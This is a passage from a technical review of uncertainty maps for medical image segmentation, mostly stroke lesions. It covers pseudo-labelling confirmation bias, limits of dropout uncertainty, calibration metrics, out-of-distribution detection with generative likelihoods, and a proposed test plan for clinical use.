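1. The network learns from the few labelled scans, none of which shows a faint infarct.
2. It makes a prediction for an untraced scan that does contain one, and gives the infarct's voxels a lesion probability of 0.1.
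3. The method keeps only confident predictions. Confidence here is the larger of the two class probabilities, or 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.85, every voxel in the infarct passes and receives the label "healthy".
4. The network trains on this label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln(0.9)$ = 0.105 at these voxels, and it falls only if the lesion probability falls. Suppose it drops to 0.02.
5. The network makes its next prediction with a confidence of 0.98, so the voxels pass the cut-off more easily and the cycle repeats.

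The entropy at these voxels has fallen from 0.469 to 0.141 bits, although nobody has added any information about them. With the 0.22-bit threshold from the previous section's example, the map would have flagged the infarct before pseudo-labelling but not after. The network has also learned to classify such tissue as healthy, so it will probably miss similar infarcts in new patients with the same confidence. Li and Qin call this a confirmation-bias loop and point out that it can't be detected from confidence alone.

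The loop isn't inevitable, and pseudo-labels help on average if most of the early predictions are right. Li and Qin's own semi-supervised method raised Dice for brain tumours from 0.76 to 0.85 with the same 25 labelled scans. The danger is greatest for types of lesion missing from the labelled scans, because there is no true label to raise the probability again.

Many methods take their pseudo-labels from a "teacher", a slowly updated copy of the network. The slow updates smooth out random fluctuations but offer little protection against a mistake the network keeps making. Training usually lasts for many thousands of updates. If each one keeps 99% of the teacher's weights and takes 1% from the current network, only 37% of the original teacher remains after 100 updates, and less than 1% after 500.

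Li and Qin try to break the loop by separating confidence from uncertainty. Their network has two decoders, the parts that turn its internal features into a mask, and each has a teacher copy. The method measures confidence from the average of all four predictions and uncertainty from the disagreement between the two decoders. Only voxels with high confidence and low disagreement supply pseudo-labels. Ordinary pseudo-labels covered about 56–64% of pancreas voxels, and the full method raised this to over 86%.

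The disagreement score by itself seems to help only modestly. Removing it lowered average Dice over six settings from 0.862 to 0.857. The decoders also share an encoder and train on each other's predictions, so they can still make the same mistake. Li and Qin measured how accurate the pseudo-labels were, but not whether disagreement was higher where the pseudo-labels were wrong.

### A generator's map does not depend on the labels

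Like $\sigma$ in the 2019 study, the map from any generator trained without labels stays the same for a patient however many labelled scans the segmentation network was trained on, so it can't reflect what that network hasn't learned. The invented figures below show how this affects the map's usefulness for one patient.

| Labelled scans | Wrong voxels | Voxels flagged | Flagged and wrong | Precision | Recall |
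|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 900 | 60% | 45% |
| 5,000 | 600 | 1,500 | 200 | 13% | 33% |

A radiologist would see the same overlay in both cases. In the first, most flags mark real errors, but more than half of the errors are unflagged. In the second, most flags are false alarms.

A generative model's uncertainty about how scans look can be measured by training several copies and comparing their outputs. Ekmekci and Cetin showed this for CT images reconstructed from reduced measurements. They trained five copies of a generative network on each of 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of 11,220 images, drew 128 samples from each copy and measured how much the copies' average images differed. The differences shrank as the training set grew. Ekmekci and Cetin also point out that repeated samples from a single copy don't measure this uncertainty, because they all come from one set of weights.

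A hospital with 10,000 untraced scans and 50 traced ones could have a well-trained generator, whose copies produce nearly the same output, but a poorly trained segmentation network. Researchers could use held-out labelled patients to convert the generator's values into error probabilities, and repeat this for each version of the network. That would correct the scale of the map, but not its pattern of high and low values.

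The independence does have one advantage, because the generator takes no part in the pseudo-label loop. If the segmentation network has learned from its own pseudo-labels to mark a faint infarct as healthy, the generator's map may still have high values there, as long as the infarct looks unusual enough.

### Why dropout spread can ignore the training set

Monte Carlo dropout uses the segmentation network itself, so its map could in principle show the effect of scarce labels, but a model with a single weight shows why it may not.

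Let the output be $wx$, where $w$ is a fixed weight and $x$ the input. Dropout sets the input to zero with probability $p$, and otherwise divides it by $1-p$ so that the average output stays at $wx$. The average squared output is $(1-p) \times w^2x^2/(1-p)^2$. Subtracting the squared average gives the variance:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{w^2x^2}{1-p} - w^2x^2 = w^2x^2\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The spread is the square root:

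$$\text{SD} = |wx|\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

At $p$ = 0.15, the rate in the 2019 stroke study, and $wx$ = 1, the spread is 0.42. The formula doesn't include the number of training scans. If $w$ were estimated by ordinary regression from $n$ noisy measurements, with inputs of about 1 and a noise standard deviation of 1, the standard error of $wx$ would be about $1/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.14 with 50 measurements and 0.014 with 5,000, so the real uncertainty falls tenfold while the dropout spread stays at 0.42.

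Training this model with dropout changes the spread to 0.36 but leaves it just as insensitive to $n$, because under squared error with no other penalty, dropout multiplies the best-fitting weight by $1-p$ whatever the size of the dataset. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) reports a similar insensitivity to noise in the data. In single-layer linear networks, the spread changed with the dropout rate, but not when the standard deviation of the training data rose from 1 to 10.

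The formula doesn't carry over exactly to a trained deep network. With many inputs the variance is $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2$, so it depends on how the network distributes its weights. If 100 equal inputs together give an output of 1, the spread is 0.042 instead of 0.42. More data could change how the network distributes its weights, and therefore the spread, but not necessarily by the right amount or even in the right direction.

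Experiments with nonlinear networks mostly support this caution. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) used two-dimensional data with a hole in the middle. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that handles missing data well, gave higher uncertainty inside the hole. The dropout spread stayed constant across the whole range, although the network's errors were large in the hole. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), changing the dropout rate, the length of training or the network design produced highly inconsistent maps from the same data. The spread in a deep network can therefore vary for reasons unrelated to the amount of training data.

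One remedy is to tune the dropout rate to the data. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) notes that each layer's rate depends on the dataset and its size, and that a variant called concrete dropout can learn the rates during training. This fits the diffusion MRI study described earlier, in which the spread shrank with more data only when the network learned its own rates.

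In segmentation, the network's final softmax step turns extreme scores into similar probabilities. Scores of −0.5 and 0.5 give lesion probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62, while scores of 3.5 and 4.5, also one apart, give 0.97 and 0.99. Pseudo-labels push scores towards the extremes, so they can lower the dropout spread at a wrong voxel just as they lower its entropy.

### Best checkpoints and final ones

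When labels are scarce, researchers are also tempted to use the test set twice. Li and Qin point out that several popular benchmarks have no separate validation set. Some studies therefore monitor Dice on the test patients during training and report the checkpoint (a saved version of the network) that happened to score highest. A hospital can't choose a checkpoint this way if its patients' scans are unlabelled, because Dice can't be calculated without labels.

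To measure the effect, Li and Qin ran their method five times in each setting with different random seeds, and reported results for both the best and the final checkpoint. The table gives the median Dice score, in per cent, on the two benchmarks that have no validation set.

| Task | Labelled scans | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left atrium, MRI | 8 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| Left atrium, MRI | 16 | 91.4 | 90.8 |
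| Pancreas, CT | 6 | 82.2 | 81.1 |
| Pancreas, CT | 12 | 83.9 | 83.4 |

The differences are small but large enough to decide a ranking. With six labelled pancreas scans, the reported score for CC-Net, a rival method, was 81.9 at its best checkpoint, which is better than Li and Qin's final result but worse than their best one.

The random seed can matter as much. The brain tumour benchmark does have a validation set, and with 25 labelled scans the median run there scored 85.3 and the best run 86.5. Another method, TraCoCo, reported 85.7, which is above the median run but below the best.

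A study of uncertainty maps has the same problem if it uses the test patients to choose its checkpoint. It measures error detection on a network chosen for doing unusually well on those patients, and the network a hospital would use may make different errors.

### A calibration error under 0.5% with few labels

Lu, Hong and Yang (2025) report much more encouraging results in *Harmonizing Generalization and Specialization*. Their system, UnCoL, has two teachers: the usual slowly updated copy and a large medical segmentation model that stays frozen throughout training. At each voxel, UnCoL computes the entropy of each teacher's prediction and discards any prediction whose entropy exceeds a threshold. If both predictions remain, it averages them, giving more weight to the one with lower entropy.

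Using entropy for this selection during training improved the masks. With 10% of the training scans labelled, Dice on the pancreas was 0.773 with plain averaging of the teachers and 0.804 with UnCoL's selection. For outlining the thalamus and hippocampus on brain MRI, averaging lowered Dice from 0.937 to 0.930, while selection raised it to 0.944.

It protects less well against confident mistakes. A voxel like D in the first section's table, with an entropy of 0.141 bits, passes the threshold from the start. The threshold also loosens from about 0.75 to 1 during training. The entropy of a yes-or-no probability never exceeds 1 bit, so by the end the threshold excludes nothing in a two-class task such as the pancreas. The frozen teacher also isn't fully independent, because it needs location prompts, and on untraced scans these come from the other teacher's predictions. If that teacher has missed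 a structure, the frozen one probably receives no prompt there.

With 10% of scans labelled, Lu and colleagues report an error AUROC of 0.995 for brain MRI, 0.982 for the pancreas and 0.939 for tears in the wall of the aorta. ECE was below 0.5% on all three. The stroke network of Xing and colleagues had an ECE of 13.4% in the candidate lesion region. Lu and colleagues do not say which region they scored, and a difference in region could explain much of the gap.

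Suppose the paper's calibration scores cover whole pancreas scans and the organ fills 1% of the voxels. At a Dice of 0.804, with masks of equal volume, about 2 × (1 − 0.804) × 1% = 0.39% of voxels are wrong. If a network with this error rate gave every voxel a confidence of 99.9%, its accuracy would be 99.61% and its ECE only 0.29%. It would also meet the paper's other two calibration limits, an average log loss below 0.03 and a Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) below 0.02. Yet its entropy would be the same everywhere, so the map could not help find errors.

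UnCoL's error AUROC is far above 0.5, so it isn't that network, but easy background can inflate the AUROC too. If 97% of the correct voxels lie in distant background and have lower entropy than every error, the AUROC would be 0.985 even if entropy separated errors from the other 3% no better than chance.

*Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes, 2020) gives a real example of the effect. The study used Monte Carlo dropout and scored only voxels inside the brain. For whole tumours, Dice was 0.869 and ECE was 1.0%. For the enhancing part of the tumour, Dice was much worse, at 0.693, but ECE was better, at 0.3%. Jungo et al. attribute the lower ECE to the larger number of confident background voxels around the smaller target.

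Background voxels could therefore explain UnCoL's calibration result, but the test would have to be repeated near the organ to find out. Lu and colleagues also compared entropy with several alternatives by removing the most uncertain voxels first. Entropy left the lowest error rate, lower than dropout variance and dropout mutual information. This comparison is fairer because every measure was tested on the same voxels. Their pictures still show some errors in regions where the teachers were confident.

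### What changed with more or less training data

Jungo and colleagues also varied the number of scans, up to 100, used to train a dropout network on brain tumours. ECE was highest with the fewest scans and fell as they added more. They called this "troublesome", because large datasets are rare and good uncertainty estimates matter most when a network is badly trained.

That 2020 result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether the map located errors better or worse. The experiment measured only ECE, which tends to rise when a network makes more mistakes. Even with the fully trained networks, fewer than 40% of patients had well-calibrated predictions. Calibration looked good when Jungo and colleagues pooled all the voxels because overconfidence in some patients cancelled out underconfidence in others.

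A more recent experiment separates the amount of uncertainty from its usefulness. In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) graded eye disease in retinal photographs with a network that learns a range for each weight instead of a single value. They cut the training and validation data to a half and a quarter and kept the same 367 test images. The last column gives the share of images on which the network was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain.

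| Data used | Accuracy | Mean uncertainty when right | Mean uncertainty when wrong | Uncertainty matches correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70% | 0.56 | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 74% | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

With less data, the network's uncertainty rose, as it should. But it rose for both right and wrong answers, and the match between uncertainty and correctness hardly changed. The difference between 0.68 and 0.70 is smaller than the standard error for 367 images, about 0.024.

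A threshold chosen at one data size may therefore fail at another. A threshold of 0.5 looks sensible for the network trained on all the data, because it lies between the two averages. For the network trained on a quarter of the data, the same threshold is below the average for correct answers and would flag many of them.

Xu and colleagues then added a training penalty for confident mistakes and for correct answers given with low confidence. The match improved to between 0.73 and 0.76 at the three data sizes, so training can influence it directly. However, the model gave each image a single grade, so the result may not hold for individual voxels.

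None of these experiments measures how well a map finds wrong voxels as the number of labelled brain scans falls.

### A test with several label budgets

For the missing experiment, suppose a hospital has 500 traced stroke scans and 2,000 untraced ones. A label budget is the number of traced scans that one version of the system may use for any purpose.

1. Set aside 200 traced patients as the test set for every budget, and keep their scans out of the generator's training data and the pseudo-labelling.
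2. From the other 300, draw budgets of 20, 50, 100 and 300 scans, with each smaller set contained in the next. Nesting them means that a change in the results comes from added scans and not from a different mix of patients.
3. Take the validation and calibration scans from within each budget. A system that trains on 20 scans and sets its threshold on another 100 has used 120 labels.
4. Train one version with pseudo-labels and one without. Use the final checkpoint, or let the budget's own validation scans choose one.
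5. Repeat everything with five seeds, changing both the starting weights and the draw of patients, since one set of 20 scans can easily be unrepresentative.
6. Compute the entropy of a single pass, the dropout spread and the entropy of a five-member ensemble for each version. Compute the generator's map once per test patient.

With five-member ensembles, this takes 4 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 200 training runs. That is a lot of computation, although the runs with 20 or 50 labelled scans could be short.

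For each number of labelled scans, the researchers would report error detection alongside Dice, with the median and range over seeds. AUPRC is hard to compare across these results because its chance level rises when a network makes more mistakes. The share of wrong voxels that the map flags is more comparable, provided the map flags a fixed number of voxels per patient. The researchers should also report the share of completely missed lesions that the map flags.

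To test whether a map reflects what its own network has not learned, the researchers would score both the 50-scan ensemble's map and the 300-scan ensemble's map against the 50-scan network's errors. If the two maps score equally well, they are probably marking tissue that is hard for any network, and a generator's map could at best do the same.

The results could come out in several ways:

| As the number of labels falls | Likely interpretation |
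|---|---|
| Dice falls, and the map catches a steady share of errors | The map remains useful, although more errors get past it in total |
| Dice falls, and the map catches a smaller share of errors | The map is least reliable where the network most needs checking |
| Pseudo-labels keep Dice high, but the map flags fewer overlooked lesions | Pseudo-labels have probably entrenched some mistakes |

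The last result would look like a success if a study reported only Dice. Even with 200 test patients, the estimate is imprecise. If the network overlooks 30 lesions in 30 different patients and the map flags 18 of them, the 95% interval for the flagged share runs from roughly 42% to 78%. Comparing budgets on the same patients reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them, which is another reason to keep one fixed test set.

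## Testing the map on scans unlike the training data

A test set from the training hospital shows only how well a map works on scans like the training data. But hospitals replace scanners, change protocols and admit new kinds of patient. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift, and they call a scan unlike the training data out-of-distribution. A shift can cause more segmentation errors and make the uncertainty map worse at marking them.

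### What can change

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven sources of shift. The table adds an example of each for a network trained on DWI scans of adults with stroke.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of scan | A CT scan sent by mistake |
| Part of the body | A scan of the spine |
| View | Slices cut at a different angle |
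| Image quality | Blur from head movement |
| Protocol or preprocessing | A new scanner, or software that fails to remove the skull |
| Target | An abscess, which is also bright on DWI |
| Patients | Children |

Zenk and colleagues point out that every scan from a new hospital is technically out-of-distribution, but the network may fail on only some of them, and it can also fail on familiar scans. A detector of unfamiliar scans therefore needs a separate test of whether it finds bad masks.

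### Why all the networks can agree on a wrong answer

Dropout passes and ensemble members learn from the same scans, so they can make the same mistake on a new one. Suppose five very simple networks label a voxel from its brightness $x$ alone:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w_k(x-0.6)}}$$

They have learned slightly different weights $w_k$ of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. In the training scans, healthy tissue has a brightness of about 0.4 and lesions about 0.8. A new scanner uses a different scale, on which healthy tissue has a brightness of 1.2.

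| Voxel | Brightness | Lesion probabilities | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, familiar scanner | 0.4 | 0.08 to 0.17 | 0.54 bits |
| Lesion, familiar scanner | 0.8 | 0.83 to 0.92 | 0.54 bits |
| Healthy, new scanner | 1.2 | 0.992 to 0.999 | 0.03 bits |

All five networks label the healthy tissue on the new scanner as lesion, and their uncertainty is far lower than for a real lesion on the old scanner. The training scans contained nothing as bright as 1.2, so training did nothing to lower the networks' confidence at that brightness.

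Separately trained deep networks often disagree on unfamiliar scans. In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Cerebrovascular Segmentation*, Rathore, Paul and colleagues (2025) found that an ensemble for segmenting brain vessels was more uncertain on out-of-distribution MRI, and that leaving out the most uncertain areas improved the masks. This is encouraging, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that uncertainty will rise on unfamiliar scans.

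### Head CT with 15 kinds of fault

Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation*, showed that uncertainty can fail badly. Their networks marked haemorrhages (bleeding in the brain) on head CT. The training data were 687 scans from a clinical trial at several UK sites, 221 of them with expert masks. The test data were 47 scans from another source, all with haemorrhages.

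The researchers then applied 15 corruptions to each test scan, which gave 705 copies. The corruptions imitated scanner artefacts, wrong file headers and preprocessing mistakes. The researchers also collected up to 22 scans from each of ten other datasets, including liver CT and prostate MRI datasets.

They compared confidence values from the softmax output of one network, an ensemble of five networks, and five dropout passes. For each lesion a network marked, they averaged the voxel values into one confidence score. They counted the detection as true if at least half of it overlapped a real haemorrhage. The AUC in the table is the probability that a true detection has higher confidence than a false one.

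| Fault | Softmax | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Added noise | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Flipped image | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Missing slices | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Skull removed | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Changed background value | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Intensity scaled to 10% or 1% | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Confidence scores remained useful for the first three faults. On the scaled scans, every AUC was 0.36 or less, so false detections usually had higher confidence scores than true ones, and a radiologist would have done worse by trusting the scores than by ignoring them. On scans of other organs, where every detection is false, the scores overlapped with those of true haemorrhages, so no threshold could separate the two.

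The softmax network's lead over the ensemble on normal scans is misleading. The softmax network made many extra false detections with low confidence, which raised its AUC because they were easy to flag. The scores also cover only lesions that a network marked, so the experiment doesn't test whether the uncertainty maps flag missed haemorrhages.

### Using the likelihood of the whole scan

Graham and colleagues' solution was to check the scan before segmenting it. They used the same kind of token model as Pinaya and colleagues, but in 3D. A VQ-GAN, an autoencoder trained partly by a second network that tries to tell its reconstructions from real scans, compressed each scan into a grid of 11 × 13 × 11 = 1,573 tokens from a codebook of 256. A transformer then estimated the probability of each token $s_i$ from the earlier ones, and the logarithms add up to one score for the scan:

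$$\log p(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{1573} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Normal head CTs had an average log-likelihood of −5,803, with a standard deviation of 256. Assuming natural logarithms, the average corresponds to a typical token probability of 2.5%. Colon CTs averaged −10,809, or 0.1% per token, which is below the 0.4% expected from guessing at random among the 256 possible tokens.

Both models were trained on scans with haemorrhages, so a low likelihood means that a scan is unlike the segmentation network's training data. A scan with a large haemorrhage can still have a high likelihood.

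The likelihood separated all ten foreign datasets from normal head CT with an AUC of 1.00. It also scored 1.00 for removed skulls, changed backgrounds and scaled intensities, the faults on which the confidence scores did worst. It scored 0.96 when the top slices were missing, but only 0.49 for the two milder levels of noise and 0.55 for left-right flips. (The published results cover 14 of the 15 corruptions.)

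Scans with a low likelihood also tended to be segmented poorly, measured by the number of false detections per scan. Graham and colleagues suggest that rejecting scans below −7,000 would remove most of the poor segmentations. They chose this value by looking at the test scans, so it needs to be checked on other scans. It also seems too low. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a cut-off of −7,000 would reject only about 0.2% of the scans with missing top slices, while −6,300 would reject about 65% of them, along with nearly 3% of normal scans.

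### A filter for scans, followed by a map for voxels

The likelihood works much better as a filter for whole scans than it would as a map of voxel errors. Each token covers a cube 16 mm wide, or 4.1 ml, while the missed infarct in the running example measures 1.5 ml. If a lesion of that size lowered one token's probability from 2.5% to 0.001%, the scan's score would fall by $\ln(2500)$ = 7.8, compared with a standard deviation of 256 between normal scans. Later tokens might also become less probable, but the score would have to fall by hundreds to stand out. The likelihood also doesn't depend on the mask, so it can't show which labels in an accepted scan are wrong.

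Graham and colleagues propose using the two methods in sequence:

1. Compute the likelihood of the whole scan.
2. If it is too low, withhold the automatic mask and send the scan to a person.
3. Otherwise, segment the scan and show the uncertainty map.

This division of work is sensible because the confidence scores still worked on the mild noise and flips that the filter let through. But neither step addresses the danger that, when a scan is flipped left to right, the network may segment the lesion perfectly and place it on the wrong side of the brain.

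Their longer follow-up, *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues, 2023), adds a little evidence from real faults. The three training scans with the lowest likelihood showed misalignment, a missing top of the brain and motion blur. The other faults were artificial, and the 705 corrupted scans came from only 47 patients.

### The high-likelihood objection

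Generative models sometimes give images unlike their training data a higher likelihood than images similar to it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found this in three families of model, including PixelCNN. Models trained on photographs of objects such as dogs and trucks gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs of those objects.

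A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has 1,000 independent pixels, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its log-likelihood is a constant minus half the sum of the squared pixel values. For typical images that sum is about 1,000, so their log-likelihoods average about 500 below the constant, with a standard deviation of about 22. A blank image with every pixel at 0 has a log-likelihood equal to the constant, the highest possible value, even though it looks nothing like the training images. Real models are more complex, but *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also links the problem to images simpler than the training set.

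Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, responded with a test of whether an image's likelihood is typical of the training data, which can also flag likelihoods that are too high. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) more cautiously suggested that researchers might avoid using PixelCNN++ and similar models to detect unfamiliar images until the problem was solved. The 2019 stroke study's 3DPixelCNN belongs to the same family, but its map uses the spread of predictions instead of the likelihood.

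Graham and colleagues replied in 2022 that the failure did not occur in their experiments. That is true of their final model, but their own comparison of designs contains clear examples of it:

| Version of the token model | Head MRI | Hippocampus MRI | Skull removed | Intensity at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three compression layers, squared error | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Four layers, squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
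| Four layers, squared error, adversarial training | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Four layers, final version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.00 means that every unfamiliar scan had a higher likelihood than every normal one. A filter that rejects only low likelihoods would have accepted every unfamiliar scan if it accepted even one normal scan. Adding an upper limit could have caught the unfamiliar scans, since the two groups did not overlap.

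The 2023 follow-up suggests that the final model may have succeeded because compression removes fine texture that would otherwise dominate the likelihood. The researchers trained one transformer on the pixels of clothing pictures and another on compressed tokens. The pixel version gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, while the token version ranked them correctly.

The result still depends heavily on the details of the method. In a second 2023 paper, *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models*, Graham, Pinaya and colleagues retrained the four-layer model with a more exact transformer. Its AUC for the strongest noise was 0.46, compared with 0.98 in the 2022 paper. They also found that maps of token likelihood often showed missing slices and missing skulls as normal, because blank regions are easy to predict. The 2022 paper had reported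 that such maps located these faults well.

Their alternative adds different amounts of noise to the compressed scan, removes it with a diffusion model and compares the results with the original. With four layers, it scored 1.00 for the two stronger noise levels and close to 1.00 for missing slices, but still only 0.59 for left-right flips. It failed on some very dark images when the compression was weaker. Calculating a likelihood from a diffusion model doesn't avoid the objection either, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025).

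### A filter built from the segmentation network

A generative filter can't know which unfamiliar features matter to a particular segmentation network. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*, instead measured how far the network's internal features $z$ lie from those of its training scans. With training mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the distance is

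$$D = (z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The Mahalanobis distance divides by the covariance, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the training scans hardly vary. For a network that marks Covid-19 damage on chest CT, this distance separated scans in two other datasets from scans like the training data with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.75 for dropout uncertainty. When the unfamiliar scans were instead ones with artificial artefacts, the AUC was 0.83 for the distance and 0.22 for dropout, which means dropout uncertainty was usually lower on the corrupted scans.

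The researchers also plotted each scan's Dice against its uncertainty, and counted a scan as a silent failure if its Dice was below 0.6 and its uncertainty was low. On the two other datasets, only the distance method avoided silent failures among the unfamiliar scans. But it also flagged many scans that the network had segmented well, and it missed familiar scans on which the network failed because the lesions were small or unusual.

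### Recent tests in brain imaging

Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, degraded brain tumour MRI scans from 271 patients and compared a single network with an ensemble of three. At its most severe, a bias field (a gradual change in brightness across the image) lowered the single network's average Dice only from 0.900 to 0.882. The network's ECE rose by about 25%, but its average uncertainty rose by only 5%. Disagreement between the ensemble's members rose by 23% under the same bias field and by 31% under severe blur.

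Disagreement is therefore a better sign that something is wrong with the scan, but it did not locate the wrong voxels any better, since the AUROC for them fell from about 0.87 to 0.86. Maganti saw a larger loss on retinal images, where mild noise and blur lowered Dice from 0.764 to 0.517 and error AUROC from 0.765 to 0.648. Maganti suggests flagging whole images instead of pixels once the AUROC falls below about 0.70. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is based on artificial shifts.

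In *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, Le, Khoi and Le (2026) tested a real change of dataset by training networks on either BraTS or UTSW, two collections of brain tumour MRI, and testing them on both. Their own method replaces the average and spread of the network's internal features with values from training scans, then measures how much the mask changes. A mask that changes a lot probably depends on the scan's style as well as its anatomy. The table gives the AUROC for finding the patients with the worst masks.

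| Trained on → tested on | Entropy | Ensemble disagreement | New method with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS → BraTS | 0.871 | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| BraTS → UTSW | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.895 |
| UTSW → UTSW | 0.905 | 0.852 | 0.920 |
| UTSW → BraTS | 0.760 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

Every score fell on the other dataset, and entropy's score fell the most. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.88 for entropy in the last row. Le and colleagues define failures as the worst 20% of masks in each setting, so the number of failures can't rise after a shift, even if many more masks become unusable.

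*IMPACT-Seg* (2026) found a similar advantage for disagreement on external whole-body CT scans. For its 3D network, entropy detected structures with a Dice below 0.7 at an AUROC of 0.73, while disagreement between networks trained on different parts of the data reached 0.94. But the test excluded structures that the network missed entirely, because they have no predicted region in which to measure uncertainty.

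In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) trained models to segment multiple sclerosis lesions on MRI from four locations and tested them on scans from two others, Ljubljana and Lausanne. Overlap scores, adjusted for the amount of lesion tissue, fell by more than 10% at the new locations. Molchanova and colleagues' mask disagreement score, described earlier, still performed well there, but it ranks patients and does not locate errors.

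Recent external tests of stroke segmentation mostly measure only accuracy. In Roca and colleagues' study, a standard network did slightly better than their system on familiar data but worse on data from the new hospitals, so the ranking of segmentation methods can change. There appear to be no comparable tests of voxel-level error maps on stroke MRI or CT from a new hospital. Papers on new uncertainty methods often leave out such tests too. *SegWithU* (2026), for example, lists the lack of a test on other sites, scanners or protocols among its limitations.

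### Measuring both losses

A shift test should report the drop in accuracy separately from the drop in error detection. Malinin and colleagues use a curve that combines the two, which makes systems easy to rank but can hide why a result changed. In the invented example below, a hospital applies the same network and threshold to its own patients and to patients at a new site.

| Average per patient | Home | New site |
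|---|---|---|
| Wrong voxels | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of wrong voxels flagged | 70% | 55% |
| Wrong voxels not flagged | 300 | 900 |
| Correct voxels flagged | 800 | 2,400 |

At the new site, the number of errors doubled, but the number of unflagged errors tripled to 900. If the map had still flagged 70% of errors, 600 would have gone unflagged. The other 300 were missed because the map flagged a smaller share of errors.

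A practical test for stroke could work as follows:

1. Freeze the network, the map, the whole-scan filter and all thresholds, using only data from the home hospital.
2. Collect patients from the home hospital, a new scanner there and at least one other hospital. Add real scans with movement or preprocessing faults.
3. Have the same experts trace all the scans under the same rules. *Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net* (2026) attributes some apparent errors to different conventions, such as whether enlarged ventricles count as part of an old stroke.
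4. Compare patients with similar lesion volumes, because a new hospital may simply treat smaller strokes. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* separates the two effects by dividing its scans by both scanner strength and amount of lesion tissue.
5. For each group, report Dice and missed lesions, then error AUROC, the share of errors and missed lesions flagged, and the volume of false alarms.
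6. Count the good and bad masks that the whole-scan filter accepts and rejects.
7. Repeat the test with artificial faults of increasing strength on the home patients, and report those results separately.

If error AUROC holds steady but the map flags a smaller share of errors, the uncertainty values have probably shifted together, and a new threshold may help. If AUROC falls, the map has become worse at ranking errors above correct voxels, and changing the threshold can only trade missed errors for false alarms. In either case, the home hospital's conformal guarantee may fail because the new patients are not exchangeable with the calibration patients.

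Patients with other diseases need to be counted separately. If a patient has an abscess and no stroke, the reference mask is empty, and Dice is 0 whether the network marks one voxel or 5,000. It is more useful to report how often the network marks a stroke that isn't there, and how often the filter or the map flags that error.

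## What clinical use would require

An uncertainty map could pass every technical test and still not help patients, because its benefit depends on how people use it. Developers therefore have to start by stating which decision the map should improve, who will look at it, how much time that person will have, and what happens when it flags a possible error.

### Two uses and their harmful errors

The same stroke mask can serve different purposes. In acute triage, a doctor must decide quickly whether a patient should have a thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a catheter to the blocked artery and pulls out the clot. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* describes thrombectomy as standard treatment for certain large blockages up to 6 hours after onset, and up to 24 hours in some cases. In follow-up, a doctor compares the lesion's volume on two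 scans to see whether it has grown.

| | Acute triage | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to treat now | Whether the lesion has changed |
| User | Stroke doctor on call | Radiologist or neurologist |
| Time available | Minutes | Hours or days |
| After a warning | Alert the team anyway and mark the doubtful region | Hold back the volume until somebody corrects the mask |
| Harmful error | A volume on the wrong side of a treatment limit | A false change in volume, or a missed new infarct |

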